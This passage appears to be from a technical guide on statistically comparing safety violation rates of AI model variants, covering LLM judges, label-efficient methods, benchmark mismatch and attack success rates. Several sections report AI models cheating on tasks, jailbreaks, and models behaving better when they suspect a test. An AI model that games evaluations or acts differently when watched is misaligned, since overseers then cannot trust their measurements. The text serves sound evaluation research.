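*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with the error rates estimated from a sample that people have also labelled. These estimates are noisy, which adds error to the corrected rate. If the developer measures the judge's FPR as 1% when it is really 2%, A's corrected rate is 5.1% instead of 4%.

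Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a test that allows for this. It certifies that a model's failure rate is below a limit L, using a large set of responses scored by the judge and a small set labelled by people. The tester:

1. estimates the TPR and FPR from the human-labelled set;
2. converts the limit to the judge's scale, L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L;
3. lowers L′ to allow for chance;
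4. certifies the model if the judge's observed rate is below the result.

The final threshold is

$$L' - z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n_{\text{judge}}} + \frac{L^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_{\text{unsafe}}} + \frac{(1-L)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{judge}}$ is the number of responses in the large set, and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $n_{\text{safe}}$ are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses in the human-labelled set. The last two terms grow when there are few labels, which makes the test stricter. For a one-sided 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645.

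The theorem limits the chance of a false certificate to the chosen level plus a remainder that shrinks as both sets grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the bell-curve approximation it relies on may be poor when failures are rare.

The test was tried on three public datasets. Two of them, Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), were used to test small classifiers, and a failure was a wrong label. The third, SafeRLHF, contains responses from the model Alpaca-7B with human safety labels. The judges were open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the rate of false certificates stayed at about the intended 5%.

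One of their examples shows how a small human-labelled set can mislead. The classifier's true error rate was 41%, above the limit of 30%. By chance, the judge did badly on the sample of 25 human-labelled tweets, with an estimated false positive rate of 53%. That estimate raised the limit on the judge's scale to 67%. The judge's observed rate was only 45%, so the classifier was certified. A test that used just the 25 human labels would correctly have failed it.

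A judge doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues prove that with large samples, their test has more power than the human labels alone only if

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{L^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{p} + \frac{(1-L)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-p}\right]$$

For B, with a limit of 4% and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 1.31, so the condition fails. It would hold only if the judge's FPR were below about 0.9%. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judged responses, the test would certify B about 94% of the time. An ordinary test on the 1,000 human labels would certify it about 98% of the time and needs no judge. Feng and colleagues' simulations use a limit of 25%, where false alarms matter much less.

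If the tester is already sure that the judge's FPR is below some value, ruling out higher estimates makes the test more powerful, especially with fewer than 50 labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's TPR and FPR into the estimate, and has a version for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of response than on others. If the assumed limits are wrong, though, the test can certify unsafe models too often. The developer should also choose the judge and its instructions on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the same labels used to measure its errors brings back the winner's curse.

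### Human labels for both variants

To compare A with B, the developer needs the judge's error rates on each variant, which makes four rates instead of two. Correcting both scores this way wastes information, because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and not as direct evidence about the variants.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels for both purposes. For each variant, the estimate is

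$$\hat{p} = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all responses} - \text{judge's rate on the labelled ones})$$

Suppose people find violations in 3% of the labelled responses. The judge flags 4.5% of those responses but 5.5% of the full set, which suggests that the labelled sample was unusually safe. With λ = 1, the estimate rises to 4%. If the developer picks the labelled responses at random, the bracket is zero on average however bad the judge is, so the judge's errors affect the estimate's precision but don't bias it. The tester can choose λ to minimize the noise, and that λ will be near zero if the judge is useless.

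The table shows how many human labels each variant needs for the 4% and 2% comparison if the judge also scores 5,000 responses from each.

| Use of the judge | Human labels per variant |
|---|---|
| None | 1,140 |
| Correct each score with the judge's error rates on that variant | 1,990 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 620 |

The developer therefore saves about 45% of the labels, and the comparison stays valid even if the judge treats A and B differently. Judging more responses can't increase the saving much further. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites another result by Dorner and colleagues, that the gain is at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. For this judge, the limit is about 2.3 for A and 1.7 for B.

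In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered methods also usually had more power than their own test. They accept the lower power because their method shows how often the judge errs in each direction, which helps the tester choose a better judge. Neither approach did as well as an ideal test that was given the judge's error rates in advance.

These methods treat the human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues note that people often disagree about safety, and a jury of several judge models, like the one in StepCOPS, doesn't settle such disagreements. Labelers should at least not know which variant produced each response.

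### Choosing which responses to label

With random labelling, most of the money goes on responses that are obviously safe. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes Select-LLM, a method for choosing which prompts to label. All the candidate models first answer every prompt. Select-LLM then picks the prompt where the answers of the models most likely to be the best differ most. After each label, it updates the probability that each model is the best. It leaves prompts where two strong candidates give the same answer until later, because a label can't separate them.

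Durmazkeser and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets with 156 models in total. On every dataset, Select-LLM found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. The rule has no theoretical guarantee yet, and they tested it with reference answers they assumed were reliable, not with a judge model.

The method measures disagreement by how similar two answers are, which may not work well for safety. Two refusals can share few words, while a refusal and a harmful answer may begin with the same polite sentence. A developer could compare the judge's scores instead, much as McNemar's test uses only the prompts where the scores differ. Either way, the labelled prompts are not a random sample, so their violation rate isn't the variant's overall violation rate. The method is useful for choosing a candidate, but certifying it still requires randomly drawn responses.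 The method also reduces only the number of labels, since every model must still answer every prompt.

### Predicting scores instead of collecting them

Runs are sometimes the larger expense, particularly for agents. If B and C have behaved alike on 500 prompts, C's result on another prompt gives some information about B's.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, used this idea to find the best of 100 to 200 models or prompts on a fixed set of questions. They began with UCB-E, an algorithm from Audibert and colleagues' work on best-arm identification. For violation rates, where lower is better, UCB-E next runs the variant with the lowest value of

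$$\text{score} - \sqrt{\frac{a}{n}}$$

where n is the number of runs it has had and a is a constant that controls how much to explore. A variant can come next because it looks safe or because it has had few runs. Unlike elimination, the method never drops a variant for good.

Their second algorithm also predicts missing scores. It arranges the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fills the gaps by *low-rank factorization*. This method uses the known scores to fit a short list of numbers for each model and each question, then combines a model's list with a question's list to predict the missing score. The algorithm then runs the most promising model on the question whose prediction is least certain. Zhou and colleagues found the best option with 5% to 15% of the usual evaluations. The version with predictions did better than the plain one when the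 top options were close, but worse when the leader was well ahead.

The second algorithm treats its predictions as if they were real scores. If they are systematically too favourable to one model, that model can win without being the best. PULSE, the method that Tolochinsky and colleagues proposed in 2026, corrects for this. Suppose a fixed set has n prompts and a variant has not yet answered u of them. The tester predicts a score ŝ for each of the u prompts, picks one at random, runs it and gets the real score s. The estimate of the variant's rate is

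$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{known violations} + \lambda\sum_{\text{not yet run}}\hat{s} + u\,(s_{\text{new}} - \lambda\,\hat{s}_{\text{new}})\right]$$

The last term is the error in one prediction, scaled up to all the prompts not yet run. Averaged over the random choice of prompt, this term exactly cancels the predictions and leaves the true total.

For example, suppose A has answered 200 of 1,000 prompts, with 8 violations. It would violate on 32 of the other 800, but the model predicts a 5% chance for each, or 40 violations in all. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.8% if the next response is safe and 80.8% if it is a violation. A safe response has a 96% chance and a violation 4%, so the estimate averages exactly 4%, which is A's true rate, even though the predictions were too high.

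Each single estimate is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from all the steps at which it ran the variant. With the best λ, the predictions reduce the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and real scores. If the predictions are useless, the best λ is zero and the variance is the same as for an ordinary average. Wrong predictions can make the intervals wider but not invalid, as long as the tester fixes the predictions and λ before seeing the new score.

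Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded scores from about 2,200 recent models, after using scores from a similar number of older models to learn about the questions. To identify the best model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E, which uses no predictions. A version of PULSE that used uncorrected predictions did worse than UCB-E throughout.

A developer with five variants should expect less, because the method learns from similarities between many models. The developer would need scores from earlier models on the same prompts. Even with those scores, nobody can predict answer noise. In the earlier example, A misbehaves 40% of the time on a difficult tenth of the prompts. Knowing exactly which prompts were difficult would reduce the variance of A's score by at most 37.5%. For B, which misbehaves 20% of the time on those prompts, the limit is about 18%.

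PULSE also finds the best model only for a fixed set of prompts, so a certificate about future requests still has to account for prompt noise.

### Shorter safety tests

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, describes how informative each question is. Its two-parameter version says that the chance of a safe response is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's overall safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The tester first estimates a and b from the responses of many other models. The information that a prompt gives about θ is then

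$$a^2P(1-P)$$

A prompt gives the most information about θ when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. A prompt that the model passes 99% of the time gives one 25th as much information as an equally discriminating prompt that it passes half the time. In *adaptive testing*, the tester gives the model the most informative prompt, updates the estimate of θ, and repeats.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this to six safety benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. They set aside ten models at a time, fitted the prompts' parameters on the rest, and ranked the ten using only the chosen prompts. They compared this ranking with the full benchmark's using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

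| Benchmark | Prompts | Adaptive prompts needed for a correlation of 0.90 | Correlation with as many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

The adaptive method saved at least 80% of the prompts wherever it reached 0.90, and 99.9% on AIR-Bench. A fixed short list of prompts that every model can share saved nearly as much. But random selection did just as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive method hadn't reached it with 3,000.

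The savings are so large partly because a correlation of 0.90 is easy to reach when models differ widely. On AIR-Bench, 38 prompts picked at random gave a correlation of 0.93. With 38 prompts, the standard error of A's violation rate would be 3.2 points, which is larger than the gap between A and B. That is precise enough to rank a very safe model above a very unsafe one, but not to compare two variants of the same model.

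The correlation can also be high when a short test puts many neighbouring models in the wrong order. If the test ranks ten models but reverses first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list, all five pairs are wrong and the correlation is still 0.94. A developer's variants are usually close neighbours like these. Certifying one as safer than another requires an interval for the gap between the two, which a correlation across ten models doesn't provide.

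Spagliardi and colleagues also suggest that θ separates models whose ordinary scores are all close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimates of θ ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. Near 100%, the formula stretches both the differences between scores and the uncertainty in them. Two models that respond safely to 998 and 999 of 1,000 prompts still differ by only one response, however far apart their values of θ are.

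A single θ also can't show that a model is safe in one way and unsafe in another, a limitation Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model may refuse direct requests for help with violence but still be easy to trick with instructions hidden in a document. If B differs from A only in a filter for one kind of harm, the prompts that best separated other models may not detect the change at all.

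As with rare violations, difficult prompts can still help with a close comparison if the developer knows what share of real use they make up and has checked the other prompts. If A and B misbehave only on the difficult tenth of prompts, at rates of 40% and 20%, about 80 runs of each variant on those prompts are enough to tell them apart, compared with 1,140 of each on all prompts. A short test is less risky for choosing a candidate than for certifying one, because fresh runs on randomly drawn prompts, with human labels for both variants, still protect against a false certificate.

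## What a significant difference does not show

More runs reduce only random error. If something about the test makes B look two points safer than it is in use, more runs will narrow the confidence interval but leave that two-point error unchanged.

### Prompts that don't match real use

Suppose users make two kinds of request that can lead to a violation, and the test contains them in the wrong proportions.

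| Kind of request | A's violation rate | B's violation rate | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for harmful help | 4.5% | 1% | 80% | 20% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 2% | 6% | 20% | 80% |

In the test, variant A's overall violation rate is 4% and variant B's is 2%. In use, A's rate is 2.5% and B's is 5%, so replacing A with B would double the number of violations. B is safer only if hidden instructions make up less than about 47% of requests.

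Weighting the rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of real use corrects this but makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 runs of each variant in the test's proportions, only 400 involve hidden instructions, and the standard error of the reweighted difference is 1.1 points. If the developer had drawn prompts in the proportions of real use, the standard error would be 0.6 points. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of request that the test leaves out.

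*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) found a mild case of this in a comparison of two families of open models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Among the 27-billion-parameter models, Borealis had the lower overall rate of critical failures, 15.3% against 22.8%, but its rate on the language scenarios was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's. That category contains only some of the 36 scenarios, so the reversal may be due to which ones it includes. Even so, an agency that mainly needs help with language shouldn't rely on the overall figure.

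A developer with a model already in service can take test prompts from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the candidate model write the next response. They tested this on releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did little better than chance, predicting it in 7.

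The method is less useful for small differences. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were closer to the real rates than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in the simulation. Regenerating A's responses in the same way as the candidate's should remove some of that bias from the comparison.

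OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulated deployment as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming. The largest prediction error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Outside testers without access to a company's logs can use public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but informative predictions.

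### Rates that measure different things

When testers attack a model, they often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that a judge counts as achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, the tester has to say what counts as success, which harmful goals an attacker might have, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed. In their terms, two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (*conceptual coherence*) and the rates measure those probabilities accurately (*measurement validity*).

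One of their examples concerns two *jailbreaks*, methods of getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A published study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method used 392 responses to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. The older method used only one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, at least one of 392 responses will succeed 98% of the time, so the two rates are weak evidence of which method is better.

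The number of attempts per prompt also affects comparisons between variants. In the earlier example, A misbehaves 40% of the time on a difficult tenth of the prompts, and B misbehaves 20% of the time on the same prompts. With one response per prompt, their overall rates are 4% and 2%. If the tester instead counts a prompt as failed when any of ten responses is unsafe, the rates become 9.9% and 8.9%, so B's rate rises from half of A's to about 90% of it. The first count suits users who ask once, and the second suits a persistent attacker. With either count, both variants need the same number of attempts, because comparing A's 4% with B's 8.9% would wrongly make A look safer.

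Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish attacks developed on the system under test from attacks developed on another system. This distinction matters when a developer tests a candidate on prompts that the current model failed. Suppose D misbehaves as often as A, but on a different tenth of the prompts, which overlaps with A's only by chance. On prompts where A has failed once, A would fail again 40% of the time and D only about 4% of the time. OpenAI's difficult prompts also came from failures of earlier models, which may be one reason they predicted changes so poorly.

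Measurement can fail even when the definitions match. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found some that were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Judge errors can also distort the comparison, as described earlier, even if the judge is equally accurate overall on both systems.

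These conditions are enough for a fair comparison. A comparison that fails one may still rank two variants correctly, for example if the same error affects both equally, but the tester needs evidence of that. The simplest precaution is to give every variant the same prompts, number of attempts and attack effort, and to report the judge's error rates separately for each variant.

### When a model suspects a test

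Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, as Williams and colleagues point out. The test then measures a mixture of two violation rates. Let s be the share of runs in which the variant suspects a test:

$$\text{rate in the test} = s \times p_{\text{suspecting}} + (1-s) \times p_{\text{not suspecting}}$$

Suppose A and D both misbehave 4% of the time when they don't suspect they are being tested and 1% when they do. If A suspects a test in 20% of runs and D in 80%, A's measured rate is 3.4% and D's is 1.6%. With 2,000 runs of each, a one-sided significance test at the 5% level would certify D as safer about 98% of the time, although the two are equally safe with users who give them no reason for suspicion. If both variants suspected a test equally often and reacted in the same way, their measured rates would be too low but still equal.

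Models differ in how often their internal state links suspicion of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, which put this at 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports little about how much the suspicion changed the models' behaviour, which a reader needs to know to correct the comparison.

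A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%, so the gap between them doubled from 23 percentage points to 46. The results come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

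A developer can't assume that a variant's true violation rate is higher than its score just because the variant suspects it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results in opposite directions.

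One response is to analyse only the runs in which the model shows no suspicion of being tested. If a variant shows suspicion in 95% of runs, 3,000 runs would leave only about 150. The prompts in those runs would also be unrepresentative of the full set, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing so.

Testers can instead make the test harder to recognize. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in actual use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Testers can also suppress a model's internal signal that it is being tested. A comment in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, which reports that this moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The card compares the altered model with other models in their normal state. To compare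 variants on equal terms, testers would have to suppress the signal in all of them.

Testers shouldn't dismiss a model's misbehaviour just because the model thought the setting was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such cases as important evidence, after finding that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real.

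### Comparing a model with itself

A *null test* compares a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of such comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. If the share is much higher, either the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the analysis treats several wordings of a request as independent, or something other than the model changed between the two sets of runs.

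Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran null tests on 40 configurations of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each configuration answered every question twice, and the test compared the two independent sets of answers. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, exactly the number expected by chance. Forty comparisons are a fairly weak check, though, because two significant results are also compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 17%.

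Kaplan also found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Some of that variation may be chance, but 3 points is more than the gap between A and B. The developer should run all the variants on the same servers over the same period, and make some of the null comparisons across different servers and days.

A null test, which compares A with itself, can't reveal errors that depend on the variant. It will still show no difference if the judge is more lenient towards D's style of refusal, or if D recognizes more often than A that it is being evaluated.

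### Comparing models that are known to differ

A test that never finds any difference would pass every null test. The developer should also check that the test detects a real difference, ideally one about as large as δ. One way is to replace a random 2% of A's responses with known violations, which raises its violation rate from 4% to about 5.9%. With 2,000 runs of each version, a one-sided 5% test should detect the change about 88% of the time. This checks both the judge and the analysis, provided the planted violations resemble those the variants produce.

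Gautam and colleagues tested their tool, SimpleAudit, on models with a known difference in safety because they had no Norwegian safety data with correct labels. In SimpleAudit, one model plays the user, the model under test responds, and a judge grades each conversation from 0, a critical failure, to 4. The average grade is converted to a score out of 100. They compared ordinary Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with altered versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, using eight scenarios and ten repetitions. With the strongest local models as user and judge, a random run of the ordinary version had a 98% to 100% chance of scoring higher than a random run of the altered one. With other reliable combinations of user and judge, the chance was at least 89%.

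A model that has lost its refusals is much less safe than the original, so passing this check doesn't show that a test can separate 4% from 2%. Gautam and colleagues also found that the model under test affected the score most, but the choices of simulated user and judge both had substantial effects. With a very capable simulated user, even the safe models scored so low that the differences between them disappeared.

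The repeatability check is weaker than it looks. On average, the score from one repetition differed from the ten-repetition score by 8.3 points, while the score from nine repetitions differed from it by only 0.9. The nine-repetition score has to be close because those nine repetitions are among the ten. If repetitions are independent, the ten-repetition score would typically be about 2.8 points from the long-run average.

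Some of the 38 scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, passed the same checks and others failed, so the checks can at least reject a poor measure. Gautam and colleagues stress that passing them doesn't show that a score reflects safety in real use.

For his instrument, Kaplan created known differences of several sizes by training copies of the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers and varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He then asked every copy 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The table shows the change in Qwen's share of acceptable answers, in percentage points.

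| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

Kaplan uses a series like this to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. That was about 3 points on these questions with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off or with Llama, which has no reasoning phase. For a set of 35 directly harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so that test would be no use for detecting a two-point gap. Most of the noise came from the models, not the judge, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

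The questions were easy to recognize as tests, but those that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. Kaplan doesn't rule out that recognizing them as tests affected the results.

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the difference was 30 points. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, hid about four fifths of the change. An operator who shortens or switches off reasoning to save money is running a different variant from the one that passed the test, so the developer should test every reasoning setting that customers can choose.
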